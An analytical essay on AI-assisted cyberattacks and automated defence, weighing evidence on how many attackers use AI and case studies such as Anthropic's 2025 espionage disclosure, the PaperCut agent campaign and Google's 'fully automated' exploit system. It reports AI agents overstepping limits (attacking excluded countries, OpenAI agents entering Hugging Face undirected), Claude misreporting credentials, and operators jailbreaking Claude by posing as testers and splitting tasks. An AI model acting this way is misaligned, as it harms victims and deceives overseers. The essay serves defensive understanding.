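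Microsoft's feature did roughly what the Cloud Security Alliance recommends when it acted on a sign of leaked credentials without waiting for an analyst. The speed would have been welcome if the leak had been real. The 2025 case shows how an error spreads when one company's software makes the same decision for many organisations at once, whereas an analyst who misreads an alert usually locks out one person. A single case can't show how often such systems fail.

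It is less clear that human review would have prevented the problem. An analyst who saw a single alert about a leaked password would probably have locked the account too, since checking the claim is difficult and locking an account causes little disruption. The warning sign was the number of alerts arriving together. A person might have noticed it, but a simple rule could also have limited the lockouts, for example by requiring human approval once software has locked 20 accounts in an hour.

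Such a limit can also slow the response to a real attack. In the invented theft above, the attacker takes 1,000 credentials an hour, so software that stops after disabling 20 would leave most of them working until someone answered the phone. A company can set the limit higher for accounts that matter less, or let the software exceed it when two unrelated detection systems agree. But any setting that allows a very large response to a real attack also allows a very large mistake.

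### When waiting for a person is worth it

Acting on an alert immediately is better on average than waiting for a review when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *H* is the harm the company avoids by not waiting, and *C* is the harm caused by acting on a false alarm. Equivalently, *p* must be greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that locking out an innocent employee costs $50 in lost time, and that locking out a real thief immediately avoids $5,000 of damage. The software should then act on any alert with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being real. Suppose also that wrongly closing the company's online shop costs $200,000, and that closing it in time avoids $300,000 of damage. The software should close the shop only if the chance of a real attack is above 40 per cent.

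Alerts are often less reliable than they sound. A detector that examines 100,000 events, 100 of them hostile, might catch 99 of the hostile events and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the harmless ones, producing 999 false alarms. Most people would call that detector accurate, yet only about 9 per cent of its alerts would be real. A 9 per cent chance of a real attack easily justifies locking an account, but it is far too low to justify shutting down the business.

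Whether to automate the response therefore depends on the action. Even with the same detector and the same attacker, a company should let software lock accounts but require a person's approval before it closes the shop. Leatherman suggested a similarly selective approach on the FBI podcast, though he was talking about detection. He said companies could start by using AI to look for unusual behaviour in a core group of systems, such as devices that face the internet and the logins of people with powerful access.

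The rule also helps show where the two camps disagree. If AI agents do more damage while an alert waits in a queue, *H* goes up and the software should act on weaker evidence. If the harm from leaving the shop open during a review rises from $300,000 to $3 million, the threshold falls from 40 per cent to about 6, and the detector whose alerts are right 9 per cent of the time becomes good enough to close the shop. Established controls lower *H*. A thief whose stolen password expires in minutes and opens only one segment of the network can do less damage while the analyst is reading, so a company with better controls can wait longer for a person to review the alert.

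This supports the advocates of established controls on what to spend on first. A company that automates while its passwords never expire and every account can reach everything has made *H* as large as possible, so its software must act on weak evidence and will raise many false alarms. If it fixes the passwords and permissions first, it can reserve automatic action for clear cases and for steps that cause little disruption. But established controls are slow to install, particularly in large organisations with old software, and an attacker may arrive before they are in place.

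Some companies have no analyst to review alerts. A dental practice with eight employees, for example, may have nobody to check them over the weekend. For such a firm, automatic account locks are probably worth having even if they are wrong fairly often, provided someone can undo them quickly. Otherwise, a false alarm on Saturday locks the user out for two days, as long as a human review would have taken.

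Undoing a mistake quickly reduces *C*, so the recovery Wallin emphasises helps with false alarms as well as attacks. A company that has practised restoring its systems can isolate a server on weak evidence and have it running again within the hour. A company that has never done so may hesitate even when the evidence is strong, because nobody is sure the server can be restored.

An attacker can also exploit automatic containment by faking the signs that trigger it. If a shop's software takes its site offline whenever it detects ransomware, someone who wants the shop offline only has to plant something that looks like ransomware. This is another reason to keep disruptive actions under human control, or at least to require several kinds of evidence for them. Minor actions are less risky to automate, since an attacker gains little by locking one employee out for ten minutes.

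On the FBI podcast, Hultquist described a role for supervision in securing a company's own AI agents, which can be tricked much as people can. He compared them to young soldiers. An army gives a private rules, expects some mistakes and has sergeants to catch them. He also mentioned the rule that two people must act together to use a nuclear weapon. The comparison works well for defensive software. A private can stop a stranger at the gate without asking anyone, and a sergeant can reverse that decision five minutes later. The two-person rule is deliberately slow, and armies use it for an action that nobody can reverse.

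## How many attackers use AI, and how anyone could know

A company deciding how much to automate would like to know how many of its attackers use AI. Hultquist suggested assuming that they all do. This assumption is hard to check, mainly because an attacker can rely heavily on AI without leaving any sign of it in the attack.

### Why AI use is hard to see

In *Fact vs Hype*, a January 2026 episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Microsoft security researcher Crane Hassold said people assume that attackers write phishing emails with chatbots, "but we don't really know if that's the case". Criminals were writing convincing emails decades before ChatGPT, so good prose isn't evidence of AI. Hassold divided an operation into preparation, attack and aftermath, and said researchers weren't seeing much AI in the attack itself. Another guest, the AI governance specialist Chloé Messdaghi,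 agreed that solid proof is sometimes missing.

Hassold thought attackers were more likely to use AI to research targets before an attack and to sort through stolen documents afterwards. The victim's investigators can rarely see either activity. Anthropic's data are consistent with his view. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. About 67 per cent had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5 per cent had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

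Companies that monitor networks have the same problem. The security firm Red Canary writes in *AI-powered threats* that it has "almost certainly" detected many threats that attackers developed with AI, but that defenders have a limited ability to distinguish them from other threats.

Investigators sometimes find proof, such as a recorded deepfake call or the agent instructions on the Recon server. Leaks can reveal more. CSIS cites leaked internal chats in which members of the ransomware group Black Basta routinely discussed using ChatGPT to draft phishing messages. Recipients could hardly have known that ChatGPT was involved. But few groups have their chats leaked, and those that do may not be typical.

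### What investigators and victims report

The security company Sophos comes closest to counting how many attackers use AI, because it draws on ordinary incident response work. *Nowhere, man* (Sophos, 2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. The company's responders verified one attacker's use of generative AI in that year's caseload, a deepfake video sent over social media. The target reported it promptly, so it never led to a full investigation.

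Sophos verified AI use in one of 661 cases, or about 0.15 per cent. That figure depends both on how many attackers used AI and on how often investigators could prove it, so it isn't the share of attackers who used AI. The count would be the same if every attacker used AI and Sophos proved it 0.15 per cent of the time, or if a tenth of them did and Sophos proved it 1.5 per cent of the time. Sophos considers it nearly impossible to prove that AI wrote a phishing email. In 42 per cent of cases, its investigators knew that the attacker had used compromised credentials but not how the credentials had been stolen. AI may have helped with some of those thefts.

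The Sophos cases are also rather old, ending in October 2025, and GTIG still had no evidence of attackers using agentic capabilities in the wild in February 2026. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees accounted for 84 per cent of the cases, so the figures are weak evidence about espionage against large institutions.

Mandiant's investigators reached a similar view of the same period. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of their work in 2025. In announcing it, Google Cloud (2026) confirmed that attackers were abusing AI inside systems they had broken into, but did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". It attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. This judgment about causes is compatible with widespread use of AI, because an intruder who gets in with an old password may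 still ask a chatbot what to do next.

Surveys of victims give far higher figures. Semperis, which sells security for login systems, surveyed IT and security professionals for its *Ransomware Risk Report*, which states that 84 per cent of ransomware attacks "weaponized AI in some way". CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) instead describes the figure as the share of surveyed victims who had experienced such attacks. The difference matters because 69 per cent of respondents had been targeted more than once. A company that suffered four attacks, only one of which involved AI, would still count as a victim of AI.

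It is also unclear what "in some way" includes. In the same survey, 44 per cent of ransomware victims said attackers had exploited the company's own AI agents or systems, which an attacker can do without using AI. The security company Proofpoint also surveyed professionals and concluded that AI involvement was "the norm, not the exception", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026).

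The respondents in these surveys had no better way of recognising an AI-written email than Sophos's investigators did. They probably judged by how convincing an email looked, or by what they had read about attackers. The true figure could be almost anywhere between Sophos's count, which includes only what it could prove, and the survey results, which reflect what respondents believed.

Government figures have similar problems. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud to the FBI in 2025, with losses above $893 million. It puts losses from all cyber-enabled crime in the United States at $16.6 billion in 2024. If the 2025 total was similar, the AI complaints account for about 5 per cent of losses. But the complaints leave out cases where the victim never suspected AI, and much of the fraud they describe targets consumers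 and doesn't involve hacking.

### Growth without a denominator

Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent to 56 per cent between the two halves of a year ending in March 2026. Their risk score, which runs from 0 to 100, adds together the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm.

Everyone in the sample had used Claude, so the study can't show how many attackers use no AI, or only other companies' models. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. That probably excluded people who only had Claude translate an email, which would still count as using AI "in some capacity".

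Even the rise in risk is hard to interpret, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. Suppose a sample contains 200 low-risk accounts and 100 riskier ones in the first half of the year. If investigators find the same number of riskier accounts in the second half but document only 80 low-risk ones, the riskier share rises from 33 to 56 per cent even if attackers behave exactly as before. These users did shift from building malware towards tasks inside a victim's network, which is some evidence of a real change in how they use AI, but it doesn't measure how many attackers use it.

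The security company CrowdStrike counted 89 per cent more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024, according to CSIS. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) describes a near doubling of AI-enabled attacks, which is slightly different because a group that uses AI for some of its work may also carry out attacks without it. If CrowdStrike learns that a busy group has started using a chatbot, all of that group's attacks could enter the count at once.

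A growth rate also doesn't show what share of attacks come from groups that use AI. Attacks by these groups would increase by 89 per cent if they rose from 100 to 189, or from 4,000 to 7,560. If there were 10,000 attacks in total after the rise, these groups would be responsible for about 2 per cent of them in the first case and 76 per cent in the second.

By 17 November 2026, the public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 attacks since 2023 with reported or credibly suspected AI use. Of these, 177 were from 2026, compared with 80 from all of 2025. The compilers grade the evidence and consider 146 cases confirmed. Only 57 had been reported by two or more independent publishers.

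The compilers warn that their list includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote up. AI companies and journalists have become more interested in such attacks, which would raise the total even if attackers used AI no more than before. One entry can cover a campaign with many victims, so an entry isn't equivalent to an investigation. Still, Sophos alone drew on 661 cases from a single year, so a worldwide list of 289 entries over almost four years must leave out most hacking, with or without AI.

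### What criminals tell each other

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing traces by reading what criminals write to one another. Sundriyal and colleagues searched about 373,000 posts and comments in nine fraud communities on Dread, a darknet forum, for 32 expressions related to AI. The expressions appeared in 0.30 per cent of posts and comments overall, 1.04 per cent in the hacking community and 0.04 per cent in the money-laundering community.

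These low figures are weak evidence against Hultquist, because people don't announce every tool they use. The posts also go back to February 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT, which lowers the average. In the hacking community, posts about AI drew about as many replies as other posts, and Sundriyal and colleagues think AI had become routine there. If they are right, members may mention it less as they use it more. The count can also overstate use, since someone who shares a news story about deepfakes may never have made one.

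For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) counted and read thousands of discussions on cybercrime forums. They started with 97,895 threads posted between November 2022 and December 2025, and later added material up to July 2026. They found that AI adoption was patchy until the end of 2025. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts. From January 2026, forum members took up Claude for coding in large numbers, much as ordinary programmers did.

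AI coding help is now the norm on many of these forums, but not all. Where members care most about programming, they still see it as a betrayal of their craft, and some say they can spot AI-written code by its style. This is probably the best evidence against the claim that literally all threat actors use AI, although someone who won't let a chatbot write code may still ask it to translate a message.

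The study covers only forums that anyone can join. It leaves out closed criminal groups and state hackers, whose size makes them more likely to include someone who uses AI, so it may understate how common AI use is.

Other criminals may have no reason to change. Hassold said some of the old scam emails that promise a share of a fortune have barely changed since 2005 and still make money. He estimated that 90 to 95 per cent of threat actors are after money, and thought AI did little for them because they want the most profit for the least work. That argument seems weaker now than it did in January, because Hughes and colleagues found many profit-seeking criminals adopting chatbots to do less work.

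### What "all" would require

Suppose a researcher could pick attackers at random and tell for certain whether each one used AI. If a share *p* of all attackers don't use it, the chance that *n* random picks all use it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest *p* that the sample can't rule out at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/*n*. If all 300 attackers in a sample used AI, as many as 1 per cent of all attackers could still be working without it. With a sample of 3,000, the figure falls to 0.1 per cent, and it reaches zero only if the researcher checks every attacker.

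That remaining 1 per cent would hardly matter to a defender. The more serious problem is that nobody has a list of attackers to sample from. Anthropic sees people who use Claude, and Sophos sees intruders who broke into its clients and got caught. Adding more cases of either kind wouldn't show whether a careful spy who avoids both companies uses AI.

Cases also aren't independent. Five ransomware brands accounted for 51 per cent of the ransomware incidents that Sophos handled, so 300 cases could involve far fewer than 300 attackers. Counting brands wouldn't give the number of attackers either, because brand owners rent their software to different criminals. CSIS points out that AI may make it harder to tell attackers apart, by removing the turns of phrase and coding habits that analysts use to recognise them. This makes even the total number of attackers uncertain, and that total is the denominator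 in any estimate of the percentage who use AI.

Samples of incidents also overrepresent busy attackers. If ten of 100 groups use AI and carry out 50 attacks each, and the other 90 carry out one each without it, AI users are behind 500 of the 590 attacks, or 85 per cent, despite being only 10 per cent of the groups. Even if a figure like Semperis's is right about attacks, it could be badly wrong about the share of attackers who use AI. For most companies, though, the share of attacks is more useful, since they want to know what is likely to hit them.

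### What the assumption is good for

The assumption that attackers have AI works fairly well as a baseline for planning. Many companies have taught employees to look for bad grammar in phishing emails. Sophos thinks this advice no longer works, because a chatbot can write a flawless message and imitate a brand. A company that assumes its attackers have AI will instead teach employees to question the requests in emails. This costs almost nothing and also helps against human fraudsters who write well.

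Assuming that every attacker uses AI can't help a company decide which ones to worry about, because AI use then doesn't distinguish one attacker from another. A security team with 20 suspected groups and time to investigate only three has to choose them by other criteria.

How an attacker uses AI is more informative than whether they use it. In Anthropic's sample, the most and least dangerous users used Claude for common tasks, such as hiding malware from detection, at about the same rate. But the 54 who used it to move through a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The comparison is partly circular, because the score includes how much the model contributed to the harm. It still suggests that a defender learns more from signs of an agent working inside the network than from signs that a chatbot polished an email.

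Supporters of the assumption that all attackers use AI can argue that companies lose little by acting on it even if it's wrong, but that depends on what the companies change. They lose nothing by adopting basic controls, which Sophos and Red Canary recommend whether or not attackers use AI.

Assuming that all attackers use AI does harm when it changes how a company spends its money. Sophos found that multi-factor login was missing or not fully configured in 59 per cent of incidents. A firm with 200 employees that buys a product to detect AI attacks before fixing its logins is less safe than it could have been for the same price. If its logins are already good and it has money left over, the purchase may be reasonable.

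Checking for signs of AI also takes up limited staff time. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026, and that 94.1 per cent of them were noise. The article is about companies' own adoption of AI, so the alerts don't measure how many attackers use it. They do show that when everyone in an office uses AI, treating signs of it as suspicious produces mostly noise. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, a team loses about 157 hours to noise for every 1,000 alerts, roughly a month of one analyst's work.

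A company therefore loses little by erring on the side of caution in training and basic controls, but it can lose a lot by doing so in purchases, alerts and automatic shutdowns. For those, it needs an estimate of how likely a fast, agent-driven attack is, and "all threat actors use AI in some capacity" doesn't provide one.

Assuming that every attacker uses AI could also distort later measurements. If investigators record AI use by default, or survey respondents have read that every attacker uses it, reported use will rise whether or not attackers have changed. Incident responders could reduce this risk by recording whether they proved AI use, suspected it or found no sign of it, and whether they had the logs to tell.

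## Whether AI makes attacks more successful

Even a complete list of attackers who use AI wouldn't show whether AI had helped them. Hultquist's statement that "their operations have benefited" could mean that attackers work faster, reach more targets, do things they couldn't do before, or succeed in a larger share of their attempts, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Benefit | What would show it | What can mislead |
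|---|---|---|
| Speed | Timings of the same task with and without AI | Hours of preparation that nobody recorded |
| Scale | Systems entered per attacker | Ordinary scripts can also reach thousands of systems |
| New abilities | Someone does with AI what they had failed to do without it | The attacker may have been more skilled than investigators thought |
| Higher success rate | Successes divided by attempts, against similar targets | Investigators mostly hear about the successes |

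An attacker can benefit from making more attempts even if the success rate falls. Suppose a person makes five careful attempts and 40 per cent succeed, giving two victims, while AI agents make 500 attempts and 2 per cent succeed, giving ten. An extortionist would prefer the agents, but a spy trying to get into one particular ministry would care more about the success rate.

Faster attackers can also compromise more victims without improving the attack itself. Suppose 1,000 companies install a security patch at an even pace over 20 days. An attacker who needs ten days to write an exploit finds 500 of them still vulnerable, while one who needs a single day finds 950.

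### Anthropic's espionage case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is an early account of AI agents doing most of the work in a real operation. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002.

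The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude studied the targets, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and gave approval before Claude exploited a flaw, used stolen credentials to go further into a network, or took data out.

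Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. An operator who spends ten minutes on each four-hour cycle could in principle supervise 24 targets at once, so two people could have covered the whole campaign. That would be a large gain in scale, but the real operators also had to check Claude's results, because it reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

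The campaign is much weaker evidence that AI raises the success rate of attacks. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the group broke into about 17 per cent of its targets, but nobody knows how many its staff would have broken into without Claude.

Several specialists doubted how much the AI had done. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90 per cent figure hard to believe, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She thought linking the phases of a complex attack would be difficult without people checking the results, and that existing scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the account as a whole was probably overstated.

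Mitrokotsa's point about scripts matters most for Hultquist's claim. Claude saved the group an enormous amount of time compared with a person typing every command, but may have saved only a modest amount compared with a skilled team that already had good scripts.

The percentage also depends on what one counts. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, several a second, so its share of the total number of actions would be well over 90 per cent. But the few decisions humans made included which organisations to attack. Anthropic said it had based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of activity. These are reasonable evidence that a machine carried out the actions, but weaker evidence of who contributed the skill.

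Anthropic published little that outsiders could check. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the researcher Daniel Card called the disclosure "a marketing stunt", and that the security expert Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise. These are traces that attackers leave behind, such as network addresses. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other defenders use them to look for the same attack. Without them, no other company could search its logs and confirm or correct Anthropic's count of victims.

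Anthropic used the case to argue that defenders need Claude, but it also disclosed that Claude had reported credentials that didn't work, which reflected badly on its product.

Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* says the attack Anthropic disclosed wasn't quite autonomous, but that the disclosure was valuable because only AI companies can see clearly how attackers use their models. Google can see how people use Gemini but not how they use Claude, which may explain why GTIG still had no evidence of attackers using agents in the wild in February 2026, three months after Anthropic's report.

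### The zero-day of May 2026

The zero-day exploit that Google reported in May is better evidence of a new ability. Google had "high confidence" that criminals had used AI to help find the flaw and turn it into a working exploit. The script was unusually tidy, with textbook-style explanatory notes. It also gave the flaw a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot for the code. Google also pointed to the type of flaw, an exception in the login check that the developer had based on a mistaken assumption about what the program could trust. Automated testing tools mostly look for crashes and mishandled input, so they tend to miss code that runs as written but is wrong. A language model can compare what the code does with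 what its developer seems to have intended, but a careful human reader can too, so the type of flaw only suggests that AI was involved.

The case doesn't show whether AI makes attacks more successful, because Google may have stopped this one before it began. It is also weak evidence about whether AI helps beginners, since Google described the criminals as prominent, and such people might have found the flaw without AI or paid someone who could.

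Google saw AI increase the scale of work by the North Korean group APT45, which sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thought the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI.

If AI were helping many attackers find new flaws, more zero-days should be in use. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If exploited flaws turned up independently at a steady rate of 11 per month, only about 0.2 per cent of months would have 22 or more, so the increase is probably more than luck. But August may have been an unusual month, one busy group can exploit several flaws, and defenders with AI may be noticing more of them.

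### Hundreds of break-ins through print software

The most detailed figures on results come from an attack on PaperCut, software that organisations use to manage printing. GreyNoise, a security company, runs sensors that attract attackers. Its *Agents Gone Wild* reports that on 31 August 2026 an attacker who probably spoke Russian used AI to develop and test exploits for two PaperCut flaws. The attacker practised on a private copy of the software before sending hundreds of agents against real organisations. PaperCut's maker had released emergency patches only days earlier.

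Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, reports that the agents broke into at least 440 installations in 48 countries. The attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a victim's system in under four hours. Later, the agents compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. No person could do that by hand, but an ordinary script with a reliable exploit could have. AI's more distinctive contribution was probably developing the attack quickly and working inside each network afterwards.

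The agents did less well once they were inside.

| Result | Victims | Share of the 395 identified organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents collected credentials | 280 | 71 per cent |
| Agents extracted operating system or domain secrets | 147 | 37 per cent |
| Agents gained domain administrator rights | 12 | 3 per cent |

A domain administrator controls the accounts and computers across an organisation's Windows network, so the last row is closest to a complete takeover. When the agents gained this access, it took them between five and 144 minutes. At one American high school it took seven, which left the defenders almost no time to react. The agents never gained this access in 97 per cent of the identified organisations.

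Markovic doesn't report how many installations the agents tried and failed to break into, so these figures don't give a success rate. They also don't show whether the attacker made any money. Nevan Beal of the security company Blackpoint, which investigated the campaign separately, said he couldn't confirm its end goal, according to The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026). The attacker may have planned to sell the access to others.

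The agents also attacked organisations in countries their operator had told them to avoid. GreyNoise found victims in several of the 28 countries on the attacker's list, including Russia and China. Russian police may leave criminals who live there alone as long as they don't attack Russian organisations. If this attacker lives in Russia, the agents' mistakes could lead to trouble with the police.

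### The attack Google called fully automated

On 16 November 2026 Google announced what it believed was the first cyberattack that AI had run from start to finish. The main example in Google's report was a system the researchers named exploit_agent.

As Otto describes it, exploit_agent combines several AI agents, some using commercial frontier models and others using models that run on the attacker's own machines. It continually compares the code of widely used software before and after each patch. It uses the changes to work out what the patch was meant to fix, then writes an exploit for the old version and launches it without needing anyone's approval.

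The method works because a patch reveals something about the flaw it repairs. Skilled people have long studied patches for this reason, but they must choose which are worth their time, while an automated system can examine every patch as it appears. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that a patch is public as soon as the maker releases it but protects only those who have installed it.

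Investigators also found scripts for exploring a network after a break-in, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are hidden programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells, so whoever wrote it evidently expected to find servers that others had already broken into. Success against those servers would be little evidence of how well AI works against well-defended ones.

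Data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google called the attackers Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, including an instruction to enter the keys for AI services in a configuration file rather than in a chat. It did not name a group or government. The comments are decent evidence about whoever wrote them, but attackers share tools, so someone else may have run the system.

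That instruction also shows that people were still involved in the "fully automated" intrusion. Somebody had to set up the system and pay for or steal access to the models, and probably chose to target French sites. Google claims that nobody had to steer the intrusion after that. In Anthropic's case a year earlier, people approved each major step.

Google's claim to a first covers only attacks by threat actors. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, told Information Age that this was the first example GTIG had identified of "a threat actor" using language models to automate all three stages: finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get in. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* states more broadly that no known AI model had previously been able to carry out attacks independently of human input. But OpenAI's agents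 had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer without a criminal directing them.

The case partly answers Mitrokotsa's doubt about linking phases without human checks. Invented results were a serious problem for the spies who used Claude, because a person had to check whether a supposedly valuable document was valuable. An exploit is easier to check because it gives the system access if it works, and if it fails, the system can try again or move on to the next website. Full automation therefore suits attacks on many interchangeable websites better than it suits espionage.

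The November case, though, offers less evidence of success than the PaperCut campaign. Vanderlee said the attackers gained unauthorised access to organisations, but Otto doesn't report how many websites they entered, how many attempts failed or what they took. Google also reported, according to The Jerusalem Post, that automatically linking complex attack paths makes hackers considerably better at compromising networks. That may be true, but showing it would require a count of failed attempts.

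### Why fast agents are noisy

Google found that such tools give up stealth for speed, and Otto reports that they leave noisy forensic traces even when they succeed. A careful human intruder picks one promising route and tries not to touch anything else, while an agent can try every route, and each failed login or malformed request may leave a log entry. Security Arsenal, a security firm, describes agents repeating a technique across every machine and every credential, which produces denser and more uniform traces than people usually leave.

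If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, an intruder who makes 30 attempts has a 26 per cent chance of setting off at least one, and an AI agent that makes 500 has a 99.3 per cent chance. In practice the attempts resemble one another, so a detector that misses the first may miss them all, but the agent still gives defenders many more chances to detect it.

Companies can take advantage of this with decoys, such as a fake administrator account. An AI agent that tries every account will eventually try the fake one, though a cautious human spy may notice something odd and leave it alone. Alerts from the account are also unlikely to be false, because no employee has any reason to use it. GreyNoise's sensors work on a similar principle across the internet.

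AI companies can also detect noisy attacks. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign because the activity went on for so long, even though each task looked harmless on its own. An attacker who runs a model privately avoids detection by an AI company but still leaves traces on the victim's network.

The noise that AI agents leave in logs is less useful to defenders when an attack is over in minutes. The high school that lost control of its network in seven minutes may have had excellent evidence in its logs, but too late to stop the attack. That evidence would still have shown which accounts and machines the school had to clean up, which otherwise takes investigators a long time. An attacker could also tell the agents to work slowly and access less, but would then lose much of the advantage of using them.

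PHP, a programming language behind many websites, received patches for two flaws on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. Attackers who download one of these are likely to waste their time, but defenders can't ignore them all, because a single working exploit can do a lot of damage.

### What changed after September

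On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group was still summarising its September findings cautiously, saying that "forward leaning" adversaries were "beginning" to move from simple prompts to agents. Seventeen days later, Google announced a critical inflection point. It had seen criminals automate parts of an attack in September, and by mid-November it had seen a system that joined those parts together.

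GTIG's narrower limit, on zero-days, still applied. Finding a zero-day is harder than working from a patch, because a patch shows the system that a flaw exists and where to look for it.

However, that limit never protected most organisations much, because attackers mostly use known flaws, as the PaperCut attacker did. It matters more to organisations that patch quickly, such as a well-run bank, because breaking in through their software may require a flaw that nobody has fixed.

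Otto also reports that Google saw attackers using open-source AI tools against an American aerospace organisation and others across Asia. This suggests that more than one group was using agents. Google expected such campaigns to continue because the tools are easy to adopt and to extend with new exploits.

### Do weaker groups gain state-level reach?

SecurityWeek suggested in its September headline that AI was giving poorly resourced attackers the reach of a state. The most direct test would be a controlled experiment in which beginners and experienced penetration testers attack the same practice network. Half of each group, chosen at random, would use an AI agent, and the other half would use the internet and ordinary tools. The results would show how much AI helps each group and whether it narrows the gap between them.

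Such an experiment has to be fairly large. If 20 per cent of beginners complete the attack without AI and 40 per cent complete it with AI, researchers need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Repeating the experiment with experts would take another 160 people, who are expensive to hire. The models might also be out of date by the time the researchers published.

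Records of real misuse are easier to get but don't include a comparison without AI. Guru and colleagues studied banned Claude accounts and found that technical skill accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of an attacker's risk score (a correlation of 0.28). They also saw more low- and mid-skilled users asking for help with live operations in the second half of the year.

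This fits the idea that AI lets less skilled people do more dangerous things. But the score measures how worrying a case is, not how likely the attack is to succeed. Skilled attackers may also be better at avoiding Anthropic's detection, which would leave the most dangerous of them out of the sample and make skill look less important than it is.

GTG-1002 had the highest possible score, but dozens of medium-risk users used a similar range of techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to software the group built around Claude to link the steps together. Building such software took a well-resourced team in 2025. By autumn 2026 attackers could download open-source systems that did some of the same work, so the software was probably less of an obstacle for a small group.

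Anthropic concluded from the 2025 campaign that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks on that scale. The campaign is poor evidence for this because a state-backed group ran it. The PaperCut attack is more relevant, although GreyNoise didn't establish how large or skilled the group behind it was. If it was a small criminal group, such a group can now break into hundreds of organisations within days of a patch.

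Costello's view in Information Age is more measured than SecurityWeek's headline. He thought AI lowered the cost of work that small criminal groups might once have needed a specialist to do, while government-backed groups kept an "edge" in long, sophisticated operations against chosen targets. The PaperCut figures are consistent with this. The attacker attacked whichever organisations ran vulnerable software, more than half of them in education, and gained full control of 12. Spies usually need lasting, hidden access to a particular target, which is difficult for an agent that attacks indiscriminately.
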